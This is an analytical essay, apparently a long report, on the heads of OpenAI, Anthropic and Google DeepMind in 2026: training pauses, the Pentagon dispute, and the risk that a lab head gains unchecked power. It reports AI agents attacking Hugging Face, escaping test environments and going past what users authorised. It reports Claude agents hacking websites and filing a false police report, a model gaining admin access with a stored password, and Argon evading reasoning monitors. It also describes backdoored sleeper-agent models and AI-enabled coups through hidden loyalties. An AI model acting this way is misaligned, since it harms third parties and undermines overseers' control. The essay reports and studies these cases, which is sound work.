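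They were right about the public record, so this case doesn't involve a specific promise. But Anthropic was telling investors something different from what its supporters believed. In a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, the company proposed a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for others to catch. Anthropic should not have let its supporters think it would stay behind the leading companies when it planned to be one of them.

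Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices more strongly if it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Amodei's best recent example is Mythos. In an October post relayed by Tech Trenches, he said that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June 2026 and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Customers could see that Mythos was not on general sale, and the four-month delay hurt Anthropic commercially because models age so quickly. But the size of the lost lead is Amodei's own estimate, and Anthropic could still have used the model for its own research. The restriction also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which gained access on the day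 Anthropic announced the model.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work that they could have continued.

| Company | What it stopped or held back | When | Position in early December | Part played by incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and its largest planned training run | Announced 18 August | Over; the large run went ahead on 28 August | Followed the attack on Hugging Face |
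| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | Over since 1 October | Followed an escape from a test environment |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | No confirmed release | Followed poor results in internal tests |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Disclosed 31 August | Planned to last several weeks; full restart not confirmed | Followed unauthorised actions by Claude |
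| Anthropic | Live internet access in internal tests | October | In force, with no end date | Followed further unauthorised actions |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | November | Lasts until January at least | Anthropic says none |
| Google | General release of Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Google has since planned wider access | No incident reported |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for its August slowdown. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety. Brockman said OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects while engineers worked on security, according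 to Business Today.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development, not only at release. OpenAI was therefore partly keeping an earlier promise with the August slowdown. It was also doing what any sensible management would have done after its software attacked another company.

The more immediate cause of the September pause was a research model that exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, rebuilt its research environments to work offline. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model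 training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort.

Outsiders could check part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies how to control AI systems, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised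 activity by its agents.

According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. Eleven days is short compared with the several months that usually separate major models, but a company in a close race loses something by leaving its best models idle. A company that finds real flaws, fixes them and resumes after 11 days has either worked very fast or set itself a modest standard, and the public evidence does not show which.

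Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may be the better evidence about OpenAI's priorities. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October because, in internal tests, it did not reliably keep to what users had authorised it to do. The model had not yet harmed any customers, and OpenAI was trying to win back business from Anthropic at the time. But after a summer of public incidents, releasing a model with that flaw could have hurt OpenAI more than delaying it. The company did not publish the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

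### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed model

In August, after Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, Anthropic paused its use of its riskier environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises during reinforcement learning. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) treats the two companies' pauses as similar responses to similar events. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause as long as staff followed its safety rules.

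More cases came to light in October. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, says that Claude models looking for information had exploited flaws in websites, including some run by US government agencies. One agent sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. Anthropic thought its training environments might have taught the models that finding loopholes would earn a reward. It cut live internet access from all internal tests of its agents until it was confident it could control and track them. The restriction makes the tests less realistic and so less useful for research.

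The delay of the next Claude model is different because Anthropic denies that any incident caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text and other data, from November to January so that it could protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) says that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January, and that smaller research runs continue.

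Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He thinks they usually lead Chinese labs by at most 6 to 12 months, so the delay would use up roughly 12% to 23% of that lead. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that they come from the teams that make the models more capable. Losing them may set back the company's model development more than the delay, because they would have worked on several future models.

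Outsiders cannot confirm most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic is known to have seen the original November date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic until 29 October, but they reported on the speed of progress, not the training schedule.

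One good reason to believe the delay is real is that Anthropic had already disclosed it in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have led to shareholder lawsuits. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the prospectus also described four models that reached real computer systems during tests, after an outside partner mistakenly left the internet connected. One model used a stored password to gain administrator access. Perhaps no single incident caused the delay, but a year of such incidents probably influenced the company's decision to raise its standards.

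Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing. He adds that events sometimes leave it little choice, in ways outsiders cannot easily see.

### What Google did

Google has not announced a comparable pause in training. Its nearest equivalent was to limit access to Argon. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google first gave the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, so that hackers could not misuse it, and let the US government test it early. Kavukcuoglu said that releasing such capabilities safely required "a phased approach". *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, sets out Google's safety measures. The model card from that month lists the Gemini app and several other products among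 the places where Argon would be available.

Google acted before any known harm, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did not. But its restriction affected sales, not research, and Google apparently meant it to be short.

Google DeepMind's senior researchers have shown some interest in going further. In September 2026 Shane Legg said that capabilities must not run ahead of safety and that Amodei's idea of a slowdown was worth considering, though he wanted a serious discussion of how it would work. The source is 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times article. Two of the lab's researchers, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, also criticised OpenAI's Astra because people could follow less of its reasoning than before. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Google's own report the next month found that Argon could often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it had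 a reason to, though doing so made it worse at hard tasks.

Google may have had less reason to pause. It has reported no attacks like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. This could mean that it contained its models better, trained them less aggressively, searched less thoroughly for attacks, or disclosed less.

### How much of the record belongs to each man

Hassabis is the hardest of the three to judge from his company's conduct. He put his name to ending the weapons ban, and he was running the lab when it published the Gemini 2.5 report late. The fuller report on Argon and Argon's cautious release came after he had handed daily management to Kavukcuoglu, who announced the restrictions. Hassabis supported Amodei's call to slow down, but Google did not slow its training. Outsiders cannot tell from Google's decisions whether he pressed for a slowdown and lost or did not press for one.

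Altman has a weaker record on promises that nobody could enforce. The superalignment team probably never received its promised computing power, and the cap on investors' returns is gone. The non-profit kept control after two state officials became involved. Altman signed the 2023 documents, which connects him personally to the exit agreements, but no public document shows who refused the superalignment team's requests for chips. The 2026 pauses count in his favour, though a less cautious chief executive might have ordered the first two after the same incidents. He had the most freedom to choose otherwise with GPT-6.1 Astra.

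Of the three leaders, Amodei has given up the most without a public incident forcing him to, by holding back the first Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026 and by delaying the next model. But Anthropic, under his leadership, also removed the industry's clearest promise to pause. He may be willing to slow down but want Anthropic to decide when, which would explain both. If so, outsiders have to trust his judgement each time, and a successor would have the same freedom but might not share his caution.

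Dario Amodei led Anthropic both when it dropped its promise to pause in February and when it delayed its next model in November, so his character alone cannot explain the change. Between those months, Anthropic's models broke into other people's computers, AI began to speed up the company's research, and the company became rich enough to afford a delay.

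## How much does the person at the top determine what a company does?

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told AI companies that it wanted to use their models for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused, and the government blacklisted Anthropic. Altman announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day, and Google signed one two months later. Because the companies responded differently to much the same demand, the dispute is the closest thing the industry has to an experiment on how much its leaders matter. It is still weak evidence, since the companies differed in much more than who ran them.

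### Beliefs or circumstances

One view is that the founders' beliefs and rivalries explain why the field looks as it does. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AGI, and Amodei and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they did not trust Altman. Pillay argued in 2025 that private-sector leaders' decisions mattered more than ever, because companies were releasing very advanced models every month and the Trump administration seemed uninterested in regulating them.

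Others think that competition, investors and the need to keep good researchers would push any chief executive towards the same decisions. People with very different beliefs about AI have behaved alike. Pichai said in 2025 that the biggest risk "could be missing out", and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. Amodei thinks AI could be catastrophic, yet all three men's companies have spent enormous sums on it. Helen Toner told Pillay that leaders' idealistic public statements often didn't match the "hard-nosed business logic" behind their decisions.

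Money also limits what a chief executive can choose. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei defended its $900.9 billion of commitments by saying the money would be spent over several years. He also hoped the company would earn an investment-grade credit rating and borrow, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*. Lenders would want steady revenue from Anthropic whoever ran it. Researchers limit their employers too, because they can join a rival, as Noam Shazeer and John Jumper did when they left Google DeepMind.

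Both views could be right, because a leader might decide what his own company does without changing what the industry as a whole produces.

### Research on leaders in general

Economists have tried to separate leaders' influence from their circumstances by studying what happens when the leader changes. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed about 500 senior executives across some 600 large American companies. Each executive had spent at least three years at each of at least two firms. If an executive bought other companies at an unusual rate in both jobs, the executive was probably the reason. After accounting for lasting differences between firms, Bertrand and Schoar found that differences between executives explained, on average, just over four percentage points more of the variation in company policies. The effect was larger for some policies,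 including acquisitions and cost-cutting.

However, boards choose executives deliberately. A board that wants to cut costs may hire a known cost-cutter, who then gets the credit for the board's decision. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tested this in 2013 by looking at chief executives who left for reasons such as death or ill health. Company policies changed no more than usual after those departures, but they changed more than usual after departures that the firm's situation had helped cause. This suggests that boards often decide on a new direction and then hire someone to pursue it.

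*Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, examined 57 national leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes between 1945 and 2000. Nobody chose when these leaders left, and the timing of their deaths had little to do with the economy, so an unusual change in growth afterwards was probably due to the change of leader. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average (better than about five in six) raised growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect was strong in autocracies, but they found no clear effect in democracies.

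Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that much of the measured effect of chief executives is luck. Suppose that executives have no influence at all and a company's profits simply vary at random from year to year, with variance σ². The average profit over a term of T years will still differ from one chief executive to the next, with variance:

σ² / T

Even if profits varied only by chance, a simple analysis would attribute a fifth of the variation to chief executives if each served five years. Fitza concluded that the effects found in earlier studies were hard to distinguish from chance. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that a better statistical method shows an effect well above chance, which Fitza disputed.

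The finding most relevant to AI is that national leaders matter more when fewer people can overrule them. If the same is true of companies, Amodei and Altman should influence their labs more than Hassabis, who works under Pichai. The research also gives some reason to expect a leader's habits to show more clearly in a company's policies than in its profits.

The numbers from the business studies do not apply to these AI companies. There are only three, and none has lost its leader by chance. The studies mostly concern executives who joined established firms, while Altman and Amodei helped to choose their companies' first employees and write their rules, so their influence might outlast them. Fitza's warning applies even more strongly to so few cases. For example, Hassabis gave up daily management when Google's models had fallen behind, and a lab at a low point often recovers no matter who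 runs it.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted both exclusions removed.

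In his statement, dated 26 February, Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. On surveillance, he thought the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On autonomous weapons, he thought current models were too unreliable to control them, though he did not object to such weapons in principle and had offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

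Amodei said officials threatened to remove Anthropic from their systems, label it a "supply chain risk", and force the change by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since officials were treating Claude as both dangerous and essential.

The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as Built In reports. Taken literally, this could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power and also sell to the Pentagon. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower, applying only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with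 the department, according to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

### What the other labs accepted

| Company | Decision | Terms | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused on 26 February | Would continue existing work | No mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons |
| OpenAI | Announced a deal on 27 February, amended by 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | Clauses on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions, plus technical controls that OpenAI runs |
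| Google | Signed by 28 April | "Any lawful government purpose" | Reported clauses on surveillance and weapons, but no veto over lawful operations |

Musk's xAI also agreed to supply classified systems before Google did.

OpenAI says it kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third, on automated high-stakes decisions. But the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is weaker. Its ban on using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also relies on technical barriers. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon itself.

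Within days, a 2 March amendment strengthened the surveillance terms. It rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought, which was the example Amodei had used. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, published before the details had settled, argued that OpenAI's claim about surveillance was misleading at best. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that the limits work. If the limits do work, Altman obtained most of what Amodei wanted and kept the contract. Outsiders cannot check, so nobody can measure precisely how much the two labs differ.

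Google's reported terms are looser. Its contract requires human oversight if the Pentagon uses the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Hours before the press reported the deal, more than 560 employees had asked Pichai to refuse such an agreement, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned after he failed to get safeguards added, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). But in February Google had dropped out of a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web.

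### Two courts, two rulings

The government had blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked one of them. She found that it violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, as well as administrative law, according to MeriTalk.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. The majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company could not alter the model after delivery. It also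 cited Claude's supposed refusals of government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was retaliating against Anthropic for speaking out, while the Washington majority thought it acted because the company refused a contract term. If the majority is right, another chief executive who quietly refused the same term might have faced the same penalty.

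The surviving order lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk.

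### How much was due to the leaders?

Mint's opinion piece *How Amodei's stubbornness may become a liability for Anthropic* attributes the difference to character, describing Altman as flexible and Amodei as firm. This explanation has some merit. Amodei refused under explicit threats, and Anthropic kept to his decision after a competitor had shown that a deal was available. Pressure from customers and rivals favored accepting one.

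But the two companies started from different positions. Anthropic's existing contracts already contained the exceptions, and the Pentagon was asking it to give them up. OpenAI had not yet taken on classified work and was negotiating new terms. The direct cost to Anthropic was also small, since its military contract was worth about $200 million, or 0.6% of the revenue it went on to earn in the first nine months of 2026. The blacklisting threatened far more than that, and Amodei could not know in February how far officials would take it.

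Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together over trust and safety, and they recruited people who cared about the same things. If Jared Kaplan or Daniela Amodei had replaced Dario Amodei in February, Anthropic would quite likely still have refused. The refusal is therefore better evidence about the group that founded the company than about Dario Amodei alone.

Google reversed its position on military work under the same chief executive, Pichai, so his character cannot explain the change. It let Project Maven, the drone-footage contract, lapse after the 2018 protests, but eight years later it went ahead with a Pentagon deal despite a letter from its employees (Fortune, 2026). By then Google had dropped its ban on weapons work, OpenAI and xAI had already signed deals with the Pentagon, and the government had shown what it would do to a company that refused. The condition Hassabis set in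 2014 against military use no longer restrained Google, whether he came to accept the deal or lost the argument over it.

The leaders probably explain a good part of why Anthropic refused, and rather little of why OpenAI and Google both signed.

### Would someone else have done the same?

According to the replaceability argument, a leader matters only to the extent that their likely replacement would have acted differently. By the same reasoning, a company's refusal to do something matters less if another company will do it instead.

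Amodei's refusal in the Pentagon dispute changed who supplied the military more than it changed what the military could do. The military had OpenAI's agreement within a day, by 27 February, and later had xAI's and Google's. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that the military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. By November Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

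The refusal also had effects that finding a replacement did not undo. It made the Pentagon's demand public, and without the attention that followed, OpenAI might not have tightened its surveillance clause three days later. It also led to the first court rulings on whether the government can punish an AI company for limiting the use of its model.

The argument that someone else would have done the same is most convincing for things that several companies can do equally well, such as selling a model to the government, and less convincing for founding a lab. Google would surely have built large language models without Altman, but it had already held back from releasing one widely, so the public might have gotten access to the technology a year or more later. If Anthropic had not existed, some of its researchers would have stayed at OpenAI or joined DeepMind and made those labs stronger.

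The argument is also convenient for anyone who wants to go ahead. If four chief executives each sign because the other three would, all four sign, even though the Pentagon could not have replaced any of them if they had all refused. Max Tegmark told Pillay in 2025 that some chief executives were approaching an "Oppenheimer moment", when scientists watch the military take what they have built. Oppenheimer worked for a single government project, whereas the AI companies compete with one another, which makes it easier for a government to find one that will agree.

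### Testing the popular portraits

VandeHei, summarising Kevin Roose's book, calls Amodei the survivalist, Altman the seller and Hassabis the scientist. He published these labels on 12 October 2026, after most of the events they seem to explain, so only what the men did later is a fair test of them.

A survivalist, in VandeHei's sense, believes he must build the technology before reckless people do. Such a person should be most reluctant to stop when rivals are close, yet in November Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. His earlier conduct fits the label, but only because the label is loose enough to fit opposite choices. A survivalist who feared autocracies might have given the Pentagon everything it asked for, while one who followed the example of Leo Szilard's later campaign against the bomb might have refused. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially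 the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes that the company filed to sell shares weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Someone who believed he had to win in order to restrain others would do both, but so would someone who wanted the money.

The portrait of Altman is of someone who gives people what they want, or appears to, and who wants to be the biggest and fastest "at almost any cost". The Pentagon deal fits the first part well: he gave officials the phrase "all lawful purposes" and told the public that his limits were still in place. The second part fits poorly with his proposal of 30 November to limit how capable superintelligence may become, and with OpenAI's earlier decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone who believes the portrait could call the proposal more salesmanship, since it has no details yet and requires no sacrifice from him, but if both speeding up and slowing down count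 as selling, no decision Altman makes could prove the portrait wrong.

In VandeHei's account, Hassabis wanted scientists and world leaders to govern AI. His support for a global pact on human control, also on 30 November, fits that account. VandeHei also describes him as a purist forced to sprint in a race, but Hassabis had handed the daily running of the lab to someone else two months earlier. The account may well be right about what Hassabis wants, but it is a poor guide to what Google does, because he doesn't make most of Google's decisions.

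### Where the evidence about them comes from

Biographers depend on access to their subjects. Sebastian Mallaby's long interviews with Hassabis produced detail that no outsider could match, but they also gave Hassabis plenty of time to explain himself. Quarrels between founders are more interesting to read about than chip shortages, so books are likely to give personal motives more space than they deserve. Few authors write about the heads of failed labs, which makes boldness look more likely to lead to success than it is.

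People who leak to journalists often have a grievance or a rival to help. Matching accounts from several of them can also be weaker evidence than they seem, because they may have come through one person. Many of the complaints against Altman in 2023, for example, turned out to have reached the board through Mira Murati.

Court evidence is harder to fake, but lawyers ask for documents that bear on a legal claim and quote the ones that help their side. Musk's lawsuit was about control and money, so the messages it made public mostly are too. The dispute with the Pentagon produced emails between Amodei and Michael, which Constantin reads as showing a fight over safeguards rather than access. The emails are good evidence of what each man asked for but weaker evidence of motive, because people write carefully in a tense negotiation. They also cannot show what Amodei said to his co-founders in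 private. The public has seen far less of Hassabis's correspondence than of Altman's, and Altman may look more devious partly for that reason.

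## Could the head of an AI company gain power that no one can check?

As of December 2026, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei cannot gain power that no one can check, because they still need thousands of employees, chips that other companies make, and the tolerance of governments. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models the same day. The worry is that more capable AI could free the head of a lab from these dependencies.

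### The case for worrying

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought. They examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. For the head of a lab, the argument needs four premises:

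1. AI can do the work of the people whose cooperation a leader now needs.
2. A lab can use its strongest systems internally before outsiders know what they can do.
3. One lab gets far ahead of the others.
4. The head of that lab can personally direct its systems.

Coups have always needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep working, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. Amodei similarly says that today's autocracies are limited by how inhumane the people who carry out their orders are willing to be.

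Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could weaken this check. An organisation could replace its staff with AI systems trained to obey whoever is in charge, even when that means breaking the law or the organisation's own rules. Someone could also give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it appeared to serve all its users while secretly favouring one person. If that system helped to train its successors, they might inherit the loyalty, and a government or an army might buy one of them without knowing about it. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

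Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the trigger was crude, and a loyalty that guided a system through many unfamiliar situations would be harder to plant.

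All four premises have to be true, which makes the argument look weak. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 6%

The four premises are not independent, though. AI that could do most AI research would replace many of a lab's researchers, and would do so inside the lab before anyone sold it. It would also speed up the work of whichever lab had it first. The chance that all four are true could therefore be much higher than 6%.

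### What Amodei and Altman accept

Amodei includes AI companies among the groups he fears could use AI to seize power. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks them fourth, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to include his own industry, but does so because AI companies control data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He thinks they mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

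In his June 2026 essay, Amodei argues that companies have captured governments or acted like them before, and compares AI companies to the East India Company and the giant American companies of the late nineteenth century. He worries that it is not safe to entrust AI fully to "either governments or companies". In February he had told a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power a few people had gained "almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026).

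Altman thinks fear of AI could help concentrate power. In August he said that some people were so nervous about losing control of AI that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) took this as a reference to Amodei.

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* reported that in mid-October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways the race to superintelligence might end. In the first, an international agency like the one OpenAI proposed in 2023 would oversee the strongest systems. In the second, which he called the "Demis plan", the leading labs would merge or work through one organisation similar to CERN. In the third, one developer's AI would begin to improve itself, and the company would become rich enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs",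 the chips that train AI models. Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível" na evolução da inteligência* notes that he need not have meant this literally, because a company could achieve much the same by controlling its rivals' access to computing power.

Altman named the third outcome the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力*, Yudkowsky has argued that whoever first controls superintelligence should act decisively to stop others from building dangerous versions. Yudkowsky's purpose was to prevent human extinction. In Altman's version, the company also ends up dominating the economy. Some employees took the label as a dig at Anthropic, according to Inc. Russia, although Yudkowsky has never worked there.

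Altman called the third outcome "terrible" and seemed to prefer the first. OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to support, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). But he also reportedly told staff that the company must not lose ground to its competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. The heads of the other labs could say the same. If each of them races to stop another from dominating, one of them becomes more likely to dominate. All these accounts of the meeting come from The Information's unnamed sources, so they do not confirm one another.

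### Would the staff refuse?

The best objection to the first premise is that a lab's staff can resist. More than 700 OpenAI employees overturned a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave. A chief executive who planned something illegal would need engineers to build it, security staff to ignore it and managers to keep quiet. AI researchers can also easily find work elsewhere.

Employees have a mixed record as a check on company leaders. OpenAI's staff used their power to reinstate their chief executive rather than restrain him. Google's employees got the company to abandon a military contract in 2018 but failed to stop another in 2026, even though AI was still far from able to replace most of them. Inc. Russia reported that some OpenAI employees doubted the company's safety strategy after it dismissed three safety researchers, but there is no sign that their doubts changed the strategy.

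A leader might be able to overcome staff resistance by automating only the jobs of those most likely to object and keeping a small group who were loyal or well paid. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still choose the projects and review important work. As long as they do, staff resistance is a strong protection, but it would weaken if AI research needed less human work.

### Could a lab hide what it was doing?

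The second premise is already partly true. Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale for four months in 2026 while it could use the model for its own research. Labs have good reasons for a gap between internal use and general release, including safety testing, and a law that only delayed releases would lengthen that gap.

A lab would find it harder to hide a very large operation, because the operation would need so many chips. Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI relies heavily on Microsoft. These suppliers can see how much computing power a lab uses and could cut the lab off. But a supplier generally cannot see what a customer's models are working on, and it would hesitate to act on a suspicion by cutting off a customer worth tens of billions of dollars.

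Google DeepMind depends less on outsiders, because Google designs many of its own chips and runs its own data centres. Manufacturers still have to make those chips, but no outside cloud company could shut the lab down. Hassabis's superiors at Google control this equipment, rather than Hassabis himself. Musk's companies also combine a lab with its data centres, and he runs them himself. Dependence on outsiders is therefore a stronger check on Altman and Amodei than on the men who control Google or xAI.

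### Could one lab get far enough ahead?

Competition is currently close. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each led the field in some respect since late 2025, and Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Researchers move between the companies and take ideas with them. A leader who tried to abuse a small advantage would face rivals with systems almost as good.

But a few months may not always be a small advantage. Suppose that each lab's AI doubles in some measure of capability every T months, and that the leading lab is d months ahead. The leader's systems are then better than its rival's by a factor of:

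2^(d / T)

When AI capability doubles every four months, a company with a three-month lead has systems about 1.7 times as capable as its rival's. If AI sped up research until capability doubled every month, the same lead would make them eight times as capable. Amodei fears a "runaway advantage" in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and the lead itself grows.

The formula is incomplete because being eight times better at a measured task does not give a company eight times the power, and the rival would reach the same level three months later. The leader would have to use those months to do something with lasting effects, such as denying competitors their chips. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves AI would make this kind of acceleration harder.

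### What the US government did in 2026

Even a company head with obedient AI systems and a large lead over rivals would have to deal with the state, which has police, courts and an army. The US government showed in June how quickly it could act against a lab.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same Anthropic model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards and gave a smaller group access to Mythos, which had some of those safeguards removed. On 12 June, shortly after Amodei published an essay asking for a federal power to block dangerous models, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order targeting foreign-national*,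 but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure it complied.

The Commerce Department used export controls, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the department's action the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

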